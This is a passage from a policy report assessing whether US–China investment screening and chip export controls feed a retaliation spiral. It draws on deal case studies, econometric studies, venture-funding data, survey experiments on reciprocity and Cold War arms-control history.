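| Escalation | None visible | Reported travel ban on the founders, warnings to other start-ups | Chinese export ban, carmakers short of chips, lawsuits in both countries |
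| Exit | The buyer dropped the bid | Separation within four months of the order | The Dutch order lasted seven weeks; the company is still split |

In these three cases, companies lost more the later a government stepped in. Lattice lost a buyer, Manus lost data and its biggest payout, and Nexperia lost its main assembly plant. This is a reason to screen deals before they close, and O'Melveny suggests that buyers of important Chinese technology should now consider going to the NDRC first. But three cases are too few to establish a rule, and Nexperia was a much larger and more complicated business than the other two.

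Nexperia is the only one of the three cases in which a government retaliated, and China could do so because foreign factories depended on one plant in Dongguan. China hurt Meta and some investors when it cancelled the Manus deal, but it didn't deprive the US government of anything it urgently needed.

### Deals that nobody proposed

All three cases are famous, and their fame may partly explain what happened. State media had praised Manus as a national success before it left. A less celebrated team with similar software might have sold itself to an American company without objection from Beijing. Reporters cover the disputed deals, so well-known cases make screening look more hostile and dramatic than it usually is.

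The cases also leave out deals that founders abandon because of screening, so a count of prohibitions cannot show whether screening is deterring deals or officials have stopped enforcing it. If ten founders were planning a sale like the one to Meta and all ten gave up after reading the NDRC's sentence, the number of blocked deals in the following year would be zero. It would also be zero if Chinese officials had lost interest and approved everything.

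Most of what is known about deals that never happened comes from lawyers and commentators. O'Melveny expected a chilling effect on foreign purchases of AI companies with Chinese origins, wherever they are based. Zhou told founders that they could no longer count on a lucrative sale to a foreign technology company. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, a newsletter article, says that Chinese-founded start-ups responded by dropping plans to move abroad, and Kam mentions another AI start-up that distanced itself from American business after official warnings. These accounts agree, but none gives a count of such deals. Law firms hear about clients' concerns before anyone else does, but they also earn money from those concerns.

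Public criticism began to deter American investors before the law took effect. Sequoia, a leading California venture firm, cut ties with its Chinese arm after years of criticism. That arm became HongShan, one of the investors Meta paid when it bought Manus. Benchmark's lawyers cleared its investment in Manus, but rival investors still attacked the firm in public. A venture partner who saw this might turn down the next Chinese founder without consulting a lawyer, and the lost deal would not appear in the Treasury's count of notices.

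Founders may also adapt in a way neither government wants, and Gordon suggests that some will set up abroad from the start. If a founder leaves Beijing before writing any code, Chinese officials have much less to claim and American funds have fewer reasons to hesitate to invest. China would then lose the engineers it was trying to keep, and screening offices would have no case to review.

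## What statistical studies show about capital, substitution and the AI gap

Nobody can count the deals that founders and investors gave up on, but if screening deters many deals, total investment should fall. Investment between the United States and China has fallen a long way in both directions, but it is harder to say how much of the fall screening caused, because some of the biggest drops came before the rules did.

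### Investment before and after the rules

American venture investment in Chinese start-ups fell from a peak of $17.4 billion in 2018 to less than $4 billion in 2019, five years before Part 850, according to Rhodium figures in Asia Business Daily's *Last Year, US Venture Investment in China Plummeted to One-Quarter*. Rhodium attributed the fall to a cooler market for Chinese technology companies, the trade war and the restrictions that both governments were discussing. Some investors may have left because they expected something like Part 850, but the fall shows that investment could shrink by three quarters without the rule in force.

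Chinese direct investment in the United States, which means buying or building a business there, also fell before the main American rule, FIRRMA, passed in August 2018. That law extended CFIUS's powers to minority stakes. *Why Chinese FDI in the US Won't Rebound* (Meyer, Hanemann and colleagues, 2026) traces the investment boom to 2014, when Beijing loosened its limits on money leaving the country and Chinese investment in the United States rose by almost $60 billion. Beijing tightened the limits in 2017, and investment fell back to its earlier level. It continued to decline after FIRRMA passed, and Chinese companies announced less than $3 billion of investment in 2025.

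Meyer and colleagues think policy on both sides explains why investment has stayed low, but not all of that policy is screening. Companies have cancelled, paused or delayed more than half of the Chinese clean-energy projects announced in the United States since 2022. The reasons include uncertainty about tariffs, lost subsidies and a slower market for electric cars.

Europe offers a rough comparison, since Chinese investors face the same controls at home wherever they invest. Chinese direct investment in the European Union and Britain rose 67% in 2025 to €16.8 billion, its highest level since 2018, according to *Chinese investment rises to 7-year high* (2026), a joint report by MERICS and Rhodium. S&P Global (2026) found a similar contrast in deals backed by private equity and venture firms from mainland China and Hong Kong. Between 2021 and 2025, the value of these deals fell from $26.11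 billion to $5.96 billion in the United States but rose from $12.72 billion to $14.75 billion in Europe.

S&P's European figure is less reliable than it looks. The two largest European deals of 2025 were together worth about $12 billion, and a Hong Kong firm was only one of four investors in one of them, an offer for the London asset manager Janus Henderson. If S&P counted both in full, as it seems to have done, the other European deals totaled less than $3 billion. The number of American deals, which fell from 438 to 164, is better evidence.

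European governments also screen investment. Paine, Townsend and Xu (2025), in *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?*, count 37 countries that have adopted screening rules since 1995, many of them under American influence. The European Union set up a coordinating framework in March 2019, a few months after FIRRMA. In 2021, Germany extended its rules to certain purchases of 20% stakes in high-tech companies, and Britain passed a law that lets officials reopen deals up to five years old. Few of these governments were exchanging restrictions with China as the United States was, so imitation and shared worries probably did more than retaliation to spread screening. Because Europe also screens investment, the comparison with it shows at most the combined effect of stricter American screening, tariffs and any other differences.

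For investment going into Chinese AI, Tng and George (2026), in *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market*, give yearly totals from the data company PitchBook:

| Year | Venture investment in Chinese AI companies ($ billion) | Of which AI chip companies ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10.6 | 0.2 |
| 2020 | 16.5 | 1.4 |
| 2021 | 23.3 | 2.3 |
| 2022 | 12.1 | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 11.0 | 0.8 |
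| 2025 | 10.5 | 1.6 |

Foreign investors did not cause most of the slump after 2021. Deals involving them made up 9% to 10% of the total at their peak and 3.7% in 2023. If the share was 10% in 2021, those deals fell from about $2.3 billion to $0.3 billion, while the whole market fell by $15.5 billion. Their departure would then account for roughly an eighth of the decline. This may understate their role, since a Chinese venture firm funded by American pension funds could count as domestic.

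There seems to be no published estimate yet of how Part 850 has affected investment. Six months after it took effect, the law firm Sidley, in *U.S. Outbound Investment Regulations* (2025), thought that the rules were reducing American investment in sensitive Chinese technology, and that investors had lost interest even in deals that were legal with a notice. Sidley gave no figures for this impression, and the PitchBook data cannot test it. The share of deals with foreign participants rose to 7.1% in 2025, the first year of the rules, but "foreign" includes Gulf and Singaporean funds, so other foreign investors could have replaced Americans who left. The figure also counts a whole funding round even if the foreign investor contributed only a small part.

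### What FIRRMA did to start-ups

Researchers have studied the inbound rules more. Most studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. If funding fell 50% in covered industries and 20% in the others, the estimated effect of the rule would be a drop of 30 percentage points.

Paine and colleagues summarise a study in which Fiona Paine compared the American industries that FIRRMA affected with other industries. FIRRMA made filing with CFIUS compulsory for some deals in 27 listed industries, including semiconductors and biotechnology. Relative to the comparison group, Chinese venture firms funded about 39% fewer start-ups in the affected industries. The total number of start-ups raising venture money in those industries also fell, by 10%.

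The second number is larger than the loss of Chinese investment alone could explain, so other investors must have pulled back too. Chinese investors had taken part in about 10% of funding rounds in these industries, so a 39% cut would remove about 4% of start-ups even if none of those affected found money elsewhere. American venture firms that had invested alongside Chinese ones cut their investment in US start-ups by about 29% relative to their investment abroad, and those with the closest Chinese partners cut most. One thing these firms lost was their partners' help in China, where biotech start-ups with Chinese investors had been 22% more likely than others to register a drug trial.

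Other events affected the same industries, which weakens this study. Tariffs, export controls and the pandemic came within two years of FIRRMA, and relations with China worsened fastest in the industries that the law singled out. Some of the money that left those industries may also have gone to the comparison industries, which would exaggerate the difference.

*Selective Scrutiny* compares nationalities instead of industries, using technology acquisitions from 2013 to 2023. Chinese firms bought far fewer American technology companies after FIRRMA, while firms from countries in American intelligence-sharing alliances did not cut back in the same way. But Beijing's 2017 limits on capital leaving the country came midway through that period and affected only Chinese buyers. Paine's design is less vulnerable to this problem because a general shortage of Chinese money should have affected the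 comparison industries too.

Even a few prohibitions may discourage founders. *Shielding or Stifling* (2025) studies start-ups in sectors where CFIUS blocked an acquisition between 2008 and 2017. It compares them, before and after the news, with start-ups in sectors that had not yet had such news. The affected start-ups produced 18.26% fewer patented innovations, and the effect lasted about three years. A founder who can no longer count on a foreign buyer has less to gain from a new invention. Patents are, however, an imperfect measure of invention.

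CFIUS does not choose its cases at random, however. *Technology Diffusion and National Security-Based Restrictions on Inward FDI* uses 1,054 CFIUS reviews and finds that American companies with key technologies were 81% more likely to face intervention than companies that did not innovate. The sectors with blocked deals were therefore unusual to begin with, and patenting in some of them may have been near a peak and due to fall even if the deals had gone ahead.

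CFIUS filing counts are also easy to misread, because the parties to some deals withdraw and file again. China had the most notices of any country in 2025, with 33, or 17% of the total, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *More Filings, Not More Certainty* (2026). Counted by separate deals, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada ranked highest. A high count of Chinese notices can mean that Chinese buyers are having trouble getting approval.

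### Whether screening keeps know-how at home

The costs to American start-ups would be easier to accept if screening stopped knowledge from reaching China. There is some evidence that foreign investors carry knowledge home. Paine and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Akcigit and co-authors examined foreign companies that invested in US start-ups between 1976 and 2015. After such an investment, patenting in the start-up's field rose in the investor's home country, and Chinese investments had two to three times the average effect. But companies tend to invest in fields they already plan to enter, so some of the extra patents would have come without the investment.

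Paine's work on biotechnology comes closer to measuring the effect of FIRRMA. Before the law, when one Chinese investor backed both an American and a Chinese start-up working on similar therapies, the two tended to advance together. Afterward that link weakened, and the Chinese companies fell further behind. This is the clearest sign in these studies that screening slowed a Chinese industry, but it is a correlation. It also concerns drugs, which take years of trials and depend on a few specialists. AI developers can learn a lot more than drug developers from published papers and downloadable models.

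Kateeva, a Californian company that made printers for television and phone displays, shows why the costs and benefits of screening are hard to separate. American venture firms backed it at first, then lost interest in expensive hardware. In 2016 Chinese investors, including two display manufacturers, led an $88 million round. By 2019 they had tightened their control, senior engineers were leaving, and manufacturing and know-how seemed to be moving to China. Stricter screening might have kept the technology in the United States, or it might have caused the company to run out of money three years earlier.

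Akcigit and co-authors also built a model to work out how strict the rules should be. In the model, tighter limits are worthwhile if leaked knowledge reduces US security by as much as 2.3% of national income would buy, a figure they took from past spending on nuclear deterrence. If the loss is more modest, looser limits are better. Nobody knows the real loss, so the model is mainly useful for showing officials how large it would have to be to justify tighter limits.

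### When a company loses its American supplier

A Chinese company that loses an American supplier can do without, buy from a third country or find a Chinese supplier. The spiral model works only if many companies find Chinese suppliers.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, matches American export control lists with a commercial database of who supplies whom. It compares the American suppliers of listed Chinese companies with American firms of similar size in the same industry that sold to other Chinese customers. In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares lost 2.5% relative to the market, or $857 million for the average firm and about $130 billion for all 156 suppliers. In the following years, their revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6%. They did not find new customers at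 home or in allied countries within three years.

The suppliers also dropped customers that were not on any list. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with other Chinese companies than the comparison firms did, and formed at least 60% fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared future listings or worried that an unlisted buyer would pass the goods on. A Chinese company that has done nothing to attract attention can therefore lose its supplier when another company is listed. Officials in Beijing who see this happen have little reason to believe that American controls are narrow.

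Listed Chinese companies formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers and ended up with about as many suppliers as before. Their remaining foreign suppliers, particularly in countries allied with the United States, earned more. The Dutch company ASML sold chipmaking machines to Chinese customers for years before the Dutch government restricted those sales.

This is the best evidence that controls lead Chinese companies to substitute, but the database records only that a relationship exists. A company that replaces an excellent American chip with a mediocre Chinese one therefore looks unharmed in the data. The data also end in 2022 or 2023, depending on the test, so they provide little evidence about the October 2022 controls, which affected AI most.

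### Harm and self-reliance at the same time

Some researchers argue that controls speed up Chinese technology. Crosignani and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Han, Jiang and Mei, which found that American controls had boosted Chinese innovation that relies less on American technology. In the law article *Strategic Stalemates*, Liu and Lee (2026) argue that controls often strengthen China's research and self-reliance, but this is a policy argument, not a measurement.

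The venture figures in the table only partly support this. Investment in Chinese AI chip companies rose sevenfold in 2020, the year after the United States listed Huawei, and rose again in 2021. It gradually fell after the far broader controls of October 2022, to about a third of its peak by 2024. It doubled in 2025 but was still below the 2021 level. If restrictions drew private money into Chinese chips, the 2022 controls, as the strongest, should have drawn the most.

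Chinese AI companies also raise money from the stock market and the state. In January 2026 two chip designers, Biren and Iluvatar, raised about $1.3 billion by listing their shares in Hong Kong, nearly as much as venture investors had put into all Chinese AI chip companies in 2025. Tng and George report that government-linked investors took part in more than 140 AI deals in 2025, up from fewer than ten a year before 2018.

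In *Coming to the Rescue*, Chen, Gong and Li (2022) saw the same shift during the trade war when they compared Chinese industries that were more and less exposed to it. Private venture funds cut their investment in the exposed industries, partly because start-ups there had become harder to sell or list, while government funds kept investing as before but did not add more. A trade war is different from losing chips or know-how. But if outside pressure drives private investors away and the state stays, the state ends up with a larger say in what the industry builds, which probably makes Chinese companies look less civilian to American officials.

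*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) also gives mixed evidence on Chinese adaptation. It examines the code that the Chinese company Tencent released with its Hunyuan-Large model. Tencent trained the model on Nvidia's H20, which has about three quarters of the performance of the H100 that American companies used. It made up for the weaker hardware with efficient methods, such as splitting the model into specialised parts and storing numbers less precisely. American universities that can't afford the best chips use similar methods. The controls may have taught Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently, but Tencent still relied on an American chip. A study of one model, with no comparison, also can't show whether the engineers would have used these methods anyway.

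Studies that find harm and studies that find self-reliance can both be right. Suppose a company loses access to a foreign chip and spends $100 million designing its own, which turns out to be slower. The company now does more research and depends less on the United States, but it is also poorer and has a worse chip. Patent counts and supplier lists would show the greater self-reliance, while profits and product quality would show the harm. None of these studies measures how many AI chips Chinese factories make or how good those chips are.

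### Licences that do not arrive

A year's delay in licensing has much the same effect on a buyer as a refusal. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a March 2026 survey, is the main evidence on delay. In it, 56% of companies reported average reviews of more than 180 days, but there were only 31 usable responses, so 56% is at most 17 companies. Three trade associations that want faster licensing sent out the questionnaire, and unhappy companies were probably more likely to answer. CSIS acknowledges both problems. By comparison, BIS had reported an average of 38 days for 2023.

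Companies that named China as a main market reported a median review of 210 days, against 135 days for the rest. The groups were small, with 20 and 7 companies, and applications for China may be harder to review. Several respondents believed that BIS was holding finished applications for China until its leaders decided on a policy.

Other sources also show that licensing has slowed, but their estimates of the delay differ. In a newer survey, the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 66% of companies had licences pending for at least three months and 31% for one to two years. The council represents companies that trade with China, so it has the same bias. Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff* gives a turnaround of only 76 days, still double the 2023 average. Chip exporters,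 who dominate the CSIS survey, probably wait longer than most.

Tom's Hardware also reported that Nvidia had sold no H200 chips to China months after the White House cleared the sales, apparently because of licensing delays. This affects how to interpret China's reaction to the easing of chip rules in January 2026, because if few chips arrived, Chinese officials had little to reciprocate. They also could not tell whether Washington was stalling on purpose or BIS had too few staff.

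The delays probably encourage substitution. In the CSIS survey, 88% of respondents said foreign competitors made comparable products, and they named China most often. The Business Council says lost sales in China leave American companies with less profit to spend on research. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in affected suppliers' investment in buildings and equipment, though this is different from research spending.

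### How far behind Chinese models are

If restrictions slowed China or spurred it on, the result should eventually show in its AI models. Abiri cites a figure from early 2025 that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems narrowed from nine to two percent in thirteen months, while the chip controls of October 2022 were in force. Figures like this go out of date within months and cover only released models, and laboratories may have stronger ones.

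Even an up-to-date figure for the gap would not show how large it would have been without restrictions. Suppose Chinese developers are three months behind American ones. The restrictions have slowed them by two months if they would otherwise be one month behind, but sped them up by three if they would otherwise be six months behind. Investment screening is also probably a minor influence next to chip controls, the supply of engineers, domestic funding and published research.

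Another reason the gap is a poor test of the spiral is that it may hardly change when both programmes speed up. It may also hardly change if neither government is paying much attention to the other. Evidence of a spiral would have to come from comparing each programme's pace with its pace before the restrictions. That comparison is difficult too, because AI was advancing quickly everywhere in those years.

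### Learning from a rival's model

Chinese developers can also learn from American models through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Distillation involves no investment or cross-border shipment of chips, so neither government's investment screening applies. The developer can sometimes get access to the stronger model through an ordinary account.

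None of the studies above measures how much Chinese developers have gained this way. If they have gained a lot, the narrowing gap is weak evidence that restrictions spurred Chinese progress. Chinese developers would be catching up because American models are good and easy to access, and would have done so without restrictions. Tighter investment screening could then do little to widen the gap.

In April 2026, an American move against distillation was reported within 24 hours of the news that China planned to require approval for American investment in its leading AI companies. The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* described this as an escalation in which each government was responding to the other's earlier actions. That may be true over a longer period, but a day is too short for either government to have drafted its policy in reply to the other's.

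### From a restriction to a faster rival

The studies provide good evidence that restrictions cut the ties they target, and others too. Chinese venture firms backed fewer American start-ups after FIRRMA, and American suppliers left Chinese customers that were not on any list. The studies also provide good evidence that listed Chinese companies turn to Chinese suppliers. Both findings rest on comparisons with similar companies that the restrictions did not affect.

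Lost ties plausibly then lead China to put more money and effort into its own technology. The study by Han, Jiang and Mei suggests this, as does the money that Beijing moved into chip-design software in 2025. But the government's chip programme began years before the main controls, and private investment in AI chips fell after the largest of those controls.

No one has measured whether any extra effort gave China better AI sooner than it would otherwise have had it. For outbound screening, no one has estimated even the first step. The Treasury's proposed rule could help researchers do so, because it would cover industries that Part 850 mostly did not, such as much of biotechnology. If it takes effect in 2027, researchers could compare Chinese start-ups that had American investors with similar ones that never did, and see which of them found new money, hired more engineers or gave up.

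## Experiments and surveys on reciprocity and retaliation

The spiral model assumes that people see their own country's restrictions as defensive and the rival's as hostile, and that they want to retaliate. Survey experiments can test these assumptions, unlike investment figures, which record only what companies did. Researchers describe an event to thousands of people, randomly vary one detail and compare the answers. Most of these experiments concern military disputes, but one set concerns foreign takeovers.

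### How each public reads the other side's moves

*Perspective-Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) reports a 2016 survey of people in China and the United States about two conflict scenarios, one set in the South China Sea and the other in Hawaii. Both publics thought their own side was acting defensively and the other side offensively. The bias was stronger in China. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, notes that Chinese respondents judged American intentions far more negatively than Americans judged Chinese ones.

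The researchers also asked some respondents to think first about how the other side saw the situation. This made Americans more willing to reciprocate de-escalation but made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate, because they took the other side's restraint as a sign of weakness.

Easing a restriction may not show whether a rival is greedy or frightened. The Chinese respondents saw the United States as a threat and still wanted to press harder when it held back. If Chinese officials think the same way, an unanswered concession would not prove that China is greedy.

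Americans may have become more suspicious of China since 2016. In Pew Research Center polls that Abbe cites, the share of Americans who call China an enemy peaked at 42% in 2024. The share who viewed China favourably rose from 14% in 2023 to 27% in 2026, but 71% still viewed it unfavourably.

Newer experiments are not much more encouraging. In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) surveyed the American and Chinese publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They reminded respondents of four things that theorists expect to calm people: observers can tell defensive measures from offensive ones, the two economies depend on each other, both countries have nuclear weapons, and each side's fear feeds the other's. None of the reminders easily reduced the sense of threat.

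The first reminder matters most for screening because the case for narrow, well-explained rules rests on the same idea. But a sentence in a questionnaire is much weaker than a rule whose details officials can study for months. The result is evidence against relying on explanations to reassure the public, but weaker evidence on whether a narrow rule would reassure specialists.

Other studies suggest that considering the rival's view strengthens whatever relationship already exists. Abbe describes an experiment in which students in Zhejiang, China, could send money to a partner. Those who considered the partner's view sent more when the task was cooperative and less when it was competitive. In a simulated arms race with Canadian participants, pairs did better and ended more peacefully when both players considered the other's view, but had fewer peaceful outcomes when both felt sympathy for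 each other.

*Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* covers a more cooperative setting, in which nearly 5,000 Americans evaluated a hypothetical treaty on climate change or nuclear proliferation. Some first considered the view of China's or India's leader, which raised support for agreements, although party loyalty weakened the effect. Climate change and nuclear proliferation, like AI accidents, threaten both the United States and China, so a proposal for joint AI testing might be better received than an explanation of an investment ban.

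*The Damocles Delusion* found in experiments in the United States and China that a sense of their own state's power made people see more threats, because it led them to rely on gut feeling. A reanalysis of a survey of Russian elites and a study of Cold War American documents gave similar results. This weakens the argument that China will worry less about American restrictions once it makes its own chips. A self-sufficient China could be more alarmed by a restriction even if the restriction did it less harm.

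### Takeovers by companies from closed countries

The most direct test of reciprocity in investment is Chilton, Milner and Tingley's *Reciprocity and Public Opposition to Foreign Direct Investment* (2017). In February 2015 they surveyed 2,010 Americans and 1,659 Chinese adults. Each person read about five imaginary foreign takeovers of companies in their own country and said whether the government should block them. They randomly varied the details of each deal, including how the buyer's country treated takeovers in the same industry.

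| Policy of the buyer's country, compared with no restrictions | Change in American opposition (percentage points) | Change in Chinese opposition (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Some restrictions | +11 | +8 |
| Complete ban | +16 | +19 |
| Treaty guaranteeing access | −1 | −5 |

American respondents were about 16 percentage points more likely to oppose a foreign takeover if the buyer's country banned American takeovers than if it was open to them. Describing the industry as a high national security risk raised opposition by 17 points. Saying that the buyer was Chinese, rather than simply foreign, raised it by only 6 points. Government ownership raised it by 1 point, although it is a significant concern for CFIUS.

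Chilton and colleagues could not make the same comparison in China because, shortly before the survey began, they were refused legal approval for questions about national security and rival countries. The Chinese survey therefore did not mention the United States, and its answers show how people respond to closed markets in general.

In a second experiment, respondents rated how policy should change after another country changed its own, on a scale from 0 (make foreign takeovers much easier) to 1 (make them much harder). The American average was 0.65 when the other country had changed nothing, 0.77 when it had made takeovers much harder, and 0.60 when it had made them much easier. The Chinese averages were 0.56, 0.69 and 0.48.

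A rough calculation from these numbers suggests that public opinion alone would not drive a spiral. Moving from no change to "much harder", a step of 0.5 on the scale, shifted average opinion by 0.12 in the United States and 0.13 in China, so each public wanted to return about a quarter of what it received. If policy followed average opinion exactly, the first restriction would bring a response a quarter as large, then one a sixteenth as large, and the exchange would soon fade. For a spiral to keep growing, something else must amplify the response, such as officials who react more strongly than the public.

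The American average was already 0.15 above the midpoint when the other country had done nothing. Americans' existing wish for tighter rules was therefore slightly larger than their reaction to a provocation, which fits a government following its own agenda better than retaliation. In China the average started only 0.06 above the midpoint, so the reaction was larger than the existing wish.

People also seemed readier to punish than to reward. If American support for restrictions rises by 0.12 after China tightens its rules and falls by 0.05 after China loosens them by the same amount, Americans end up wanting tighter rules than before, even though China's rules are back where they started. But the difference was not statistically significant in either country, so the researchers ran a third experiment to check it.

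Researchers told 838 Americans, recruited online, that the United States scored 3 on a scale of restrictions from 0 to 10, and gave them another country's past and present scores. When the other country stayed at 6, the average answer was 0.09 further towards tighter rules than when it stayed at 3. When it stayed at 0, the average answer was only 0.04 further towards looser rules. Punishment outweighed reward in all four such comparisons, and the difference was significant at the 5% level in two of them. The sample was younger and better educated than the US population.

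Some evidence from real politics points to the same behaviour. Tingley, Xu and colleagues, in *The Political Economy of Inward FDI Flows*, studied political opposition in the United States to takeovers by Chinese companies. Opposition was more likely when China restricted investment in the same industry, according to Chilton and colleagues' account of the study. But both governments tend to protect the same industries because they regard them as sensitive, so American politicians might have objected to those deals whatever China did.

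*Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023), a study of the US–China trade war, finds that protectionism abroad reduces public support for free trade in general in the countries it targets. If an American restriction had this effect in China, it would also harm third countries that trade with China.

These experiments apply well to inbound screening, because each side is refusing the other's buyers, but less well to the American outbound rules. A ban on American investment in Chinese AI companies doesn't stop Chinese investors from buying American companies, so a Chinese citizen who wants equal treatment may not know what an equal response would be. China could ban Chinese investment in American AI companies, but CFIUS already blocks or discourages much of that.

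### Bargaining when power is shifting

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, designed a laboratory experiment on commitment problems in which players repeatedly divide something valuable while their bargaining strength changes. The underlying model predicts that players will waste more when the game is more likely to continue, whereas in a repeated prisoner's dilemma a greater chance of continuing helps players cooperate.

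In an invented example, two players divide 100 in every round unless one starts a fight. A fight permanently reduces the prize to 80, and the winner takes all of it in that round and every later one. The declining player has a 70% chance of winning a fight now but only a 30% chance from the next round on. If there is only one round, fighting is worth 0.7 × 80 = 56 to the declining player, so the rising player can easily offer enough to avoid a fight.

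Now suppose that the game continues after each round with probability *c*. Winning a fight today also brings gains in later rounds, so fighting is worth 56/(1 − *c*). The rising player can offer at most 100 today. In each later round it needs to offer only 0.3 × 80 = 24, and it can't credibly promise more. The declining player therefore fights if 56 > 100(1 − *c*) + 24*c*, or if *c* is above about 0.58. American officials who expect the contest with China to last for decades, and expect their chip controls to become less effective, have more reason to use the controls now than officials who expect the contest to end soon.

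*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015) found that the commitment problem sharply increased conflict in the laboratory, while hiding information from the players made no significant difference when power was shifting. For screening, this suggests that notices, hotlines and other ways of sharing information would not be enough if officials fear that a rival will stop keeping its promises once it catches up. But the experimenter decides how fast power shifts in a laboratory, whereas officials have to guess how soon China will replace foreign chips, and they disagree.

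Costly signals may not work as intended. Quek found in 2016 that players with strong resolve were more likely to spend money to prove it, but their opponents did not back down as the players expected. A government that accepts losses for its own companies to show it is serious about a restriction may likewise find that the other side does not back down.

### Officials are not a random sample

Respondents in the takeover surveys decided hypothetical cases and lost nothing by blocking a deal, whereas officials know more and face lobbyists, allies and courts. But Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, combined 162 pairs of treatments tested on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that political scientists tend to exaggerate the differences in how the two groups decide. That gives some reason to take the American results seriously. Assuming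 the same of Chinese officials is harder to justify, since the main experiments in China surveyed the public.

Officials usually decide in committees such as CFIUS. In *Diplomacy by Committee*, a large experiment by Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues (2025), groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less when new information arrived. In the worked example of the spiral model, a broad rule cut a government's confidence in its rival from 80% to 57%. A committee might lose less confidence, but it would also regain less after a friendly gesture. Its initial opinion of China could therefore matter more than China's later actions.

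The speed of a decision may also affect whether a state retaliates. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer found, in *Shooting from the Hip*, that people who decide by instinct favour retaliation, while those who think carefully tend towards diplomacy. Their evidence includes an experiment under time pressure and a study of the language of American Cold War officials. An investment rule that takes a year to write leaves time for careful thought, whereas the 2025 exchange over Huawei chips, rare earths and design software took a few weeks.

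American specialists also disagree about China more than talk of a consensus in Washington implies. *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston, 2026) reports a survey of 1,270 foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public in December 2022, two months after the major US chip export controls. The experts included 255 policymakers from the Bush, Obama and first Trump administrations. Respondents rated the threat from the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. Some also read a reassuring statement by China's foreign minister that stressed debt relief for African countries, gains for everyone, or fair treatment.

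Lin and Ralston found only weak evidence of a consensus about the threat or how to interpret China's signals. The same Chinese concession could therefore persuade some American officials but not others, and the response would depend on who holds office. Ports and railways are very different from AI, however, and experts who are unconcerned about a Chinese-built railway may still want to keep Chinese companies away from advanced chips.

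Some disagreements between American and Chinese elites are also old. Carnegie's *U.S.-China Security Perceptions Survey*, from the years of the American "rebalance to Asia", found that most respondents were not hawkish towards the other country, but that the two elites wanted different distributions of global power. Reducing fear would not resolve that difference, because it is about what each side wants.

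### How far leaders can back down

Public opinion can limit officials who would rather make a deal. Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, surveyed people in China in 2015 about a leader who makes concessions in a territorial dispute. Approval rose if the leader cited China's peaceful identity or the cost of conflict to its development, accepted United Nations mediation, or promised economic sanctions instead of force. It fell if the leader backed down under American military threats, especially among nationalists.

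Sanctions are the softer option on that list. A Chinese leader who wants to avoid a military confrontation might therefore impose an export ban to satisfy the public, and American officials could mistake the ban for an escalation.

The experiment did not test tariffs, so its result for American threats may not apply to them. China suspended its October 2025 rare-earth rules after Trump threatened a 100% tariff. But the United States suspended its affiliates rule at the same time, so Chinese leaders could present the outcome as an exchange.

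*Win-Win Deescalation* (Quek and Koo, 2024) found that, during the trade war, some ways of describing a retreat as a victory reduced the political damage to the Chinese government at home. That benefit could disappear if the United States also claimed victory, even when the United States was the one backing down. A truce is therefore easier to keep if neither government boasts much about it, though politicians may find that difficult.

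American officials may also misjudge their own public. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys from 2004 to 2024 of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 ordinary Americans. The elites consistently thought the public was more inward-looking than it was. If officials make the same mistake about agreements with China, they may give up on a deal that voters would accept.

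How much public opinion constrains screening depends on whether people notice the screening. Chilton and colleagues suggest that most people find foreign investment hard to judge and may fall back on fairness because it gives an easy answer. Few voters will ever have a view on a computing threshold, so officials could probably trade one away with little opposition at home. A case like Manus, which Chinese state media had celebrated, would be much harder to give up.

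## Whether safety cooperation survives technology restrictions

A government can keep technology from a rival and still work with it on dangers they share. The United States did this with the Soviet Union for most of the Cold War. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom lasted until 1994, and in that time Washington and Moscow set up a hotline (1963) and agreed to cap their long-range missiles (1972), scrap a class of shorter-range ones (1987) and make deep cuts in long-range weapons (1991).

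CoCom and the arms talks were separate. CoCom's members met in Paris to argue over lists of banned goods, and the Soviet Union was not a member. American and Soviet arms negotiators met elsewhere, and nothing they discussed required an American company to sell anything to Moscow. The hotline's engineers also found a way to encrypt messages without revealing secret equipment to the other side. Each country sent tapes of random characters to its embassy in the other's capital, and commercial machines from Norway combined the tapes with the text.

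Trade and arms control sometimes collided. In the 1974 Trade Act, Congress denied normal tariffs to communist countries that restricted emigration, and the Soviet government renounced a trade agreement in protest. Arms negotiators kept working and finished the SALT II treaty, a second set of missile limits, in 1979. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, President Carter cut grain and technology sales and asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty. The Senate never voted, but both governments largely kept to the limits until 1986. When Soviet negotiators walked out of talks in 1983, they were protesting new American missiles in Europe, not trade restrictions.

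Tighter technology controls coincided with a stalled treaty in only one case, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which caused both. Nothing suggests that the controls stalled the treaty.

### How CoCom grew and leaked

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, finds that CoCom's controls kept expanding, still let technology leak through, and caused bitter quarrels among the allies.

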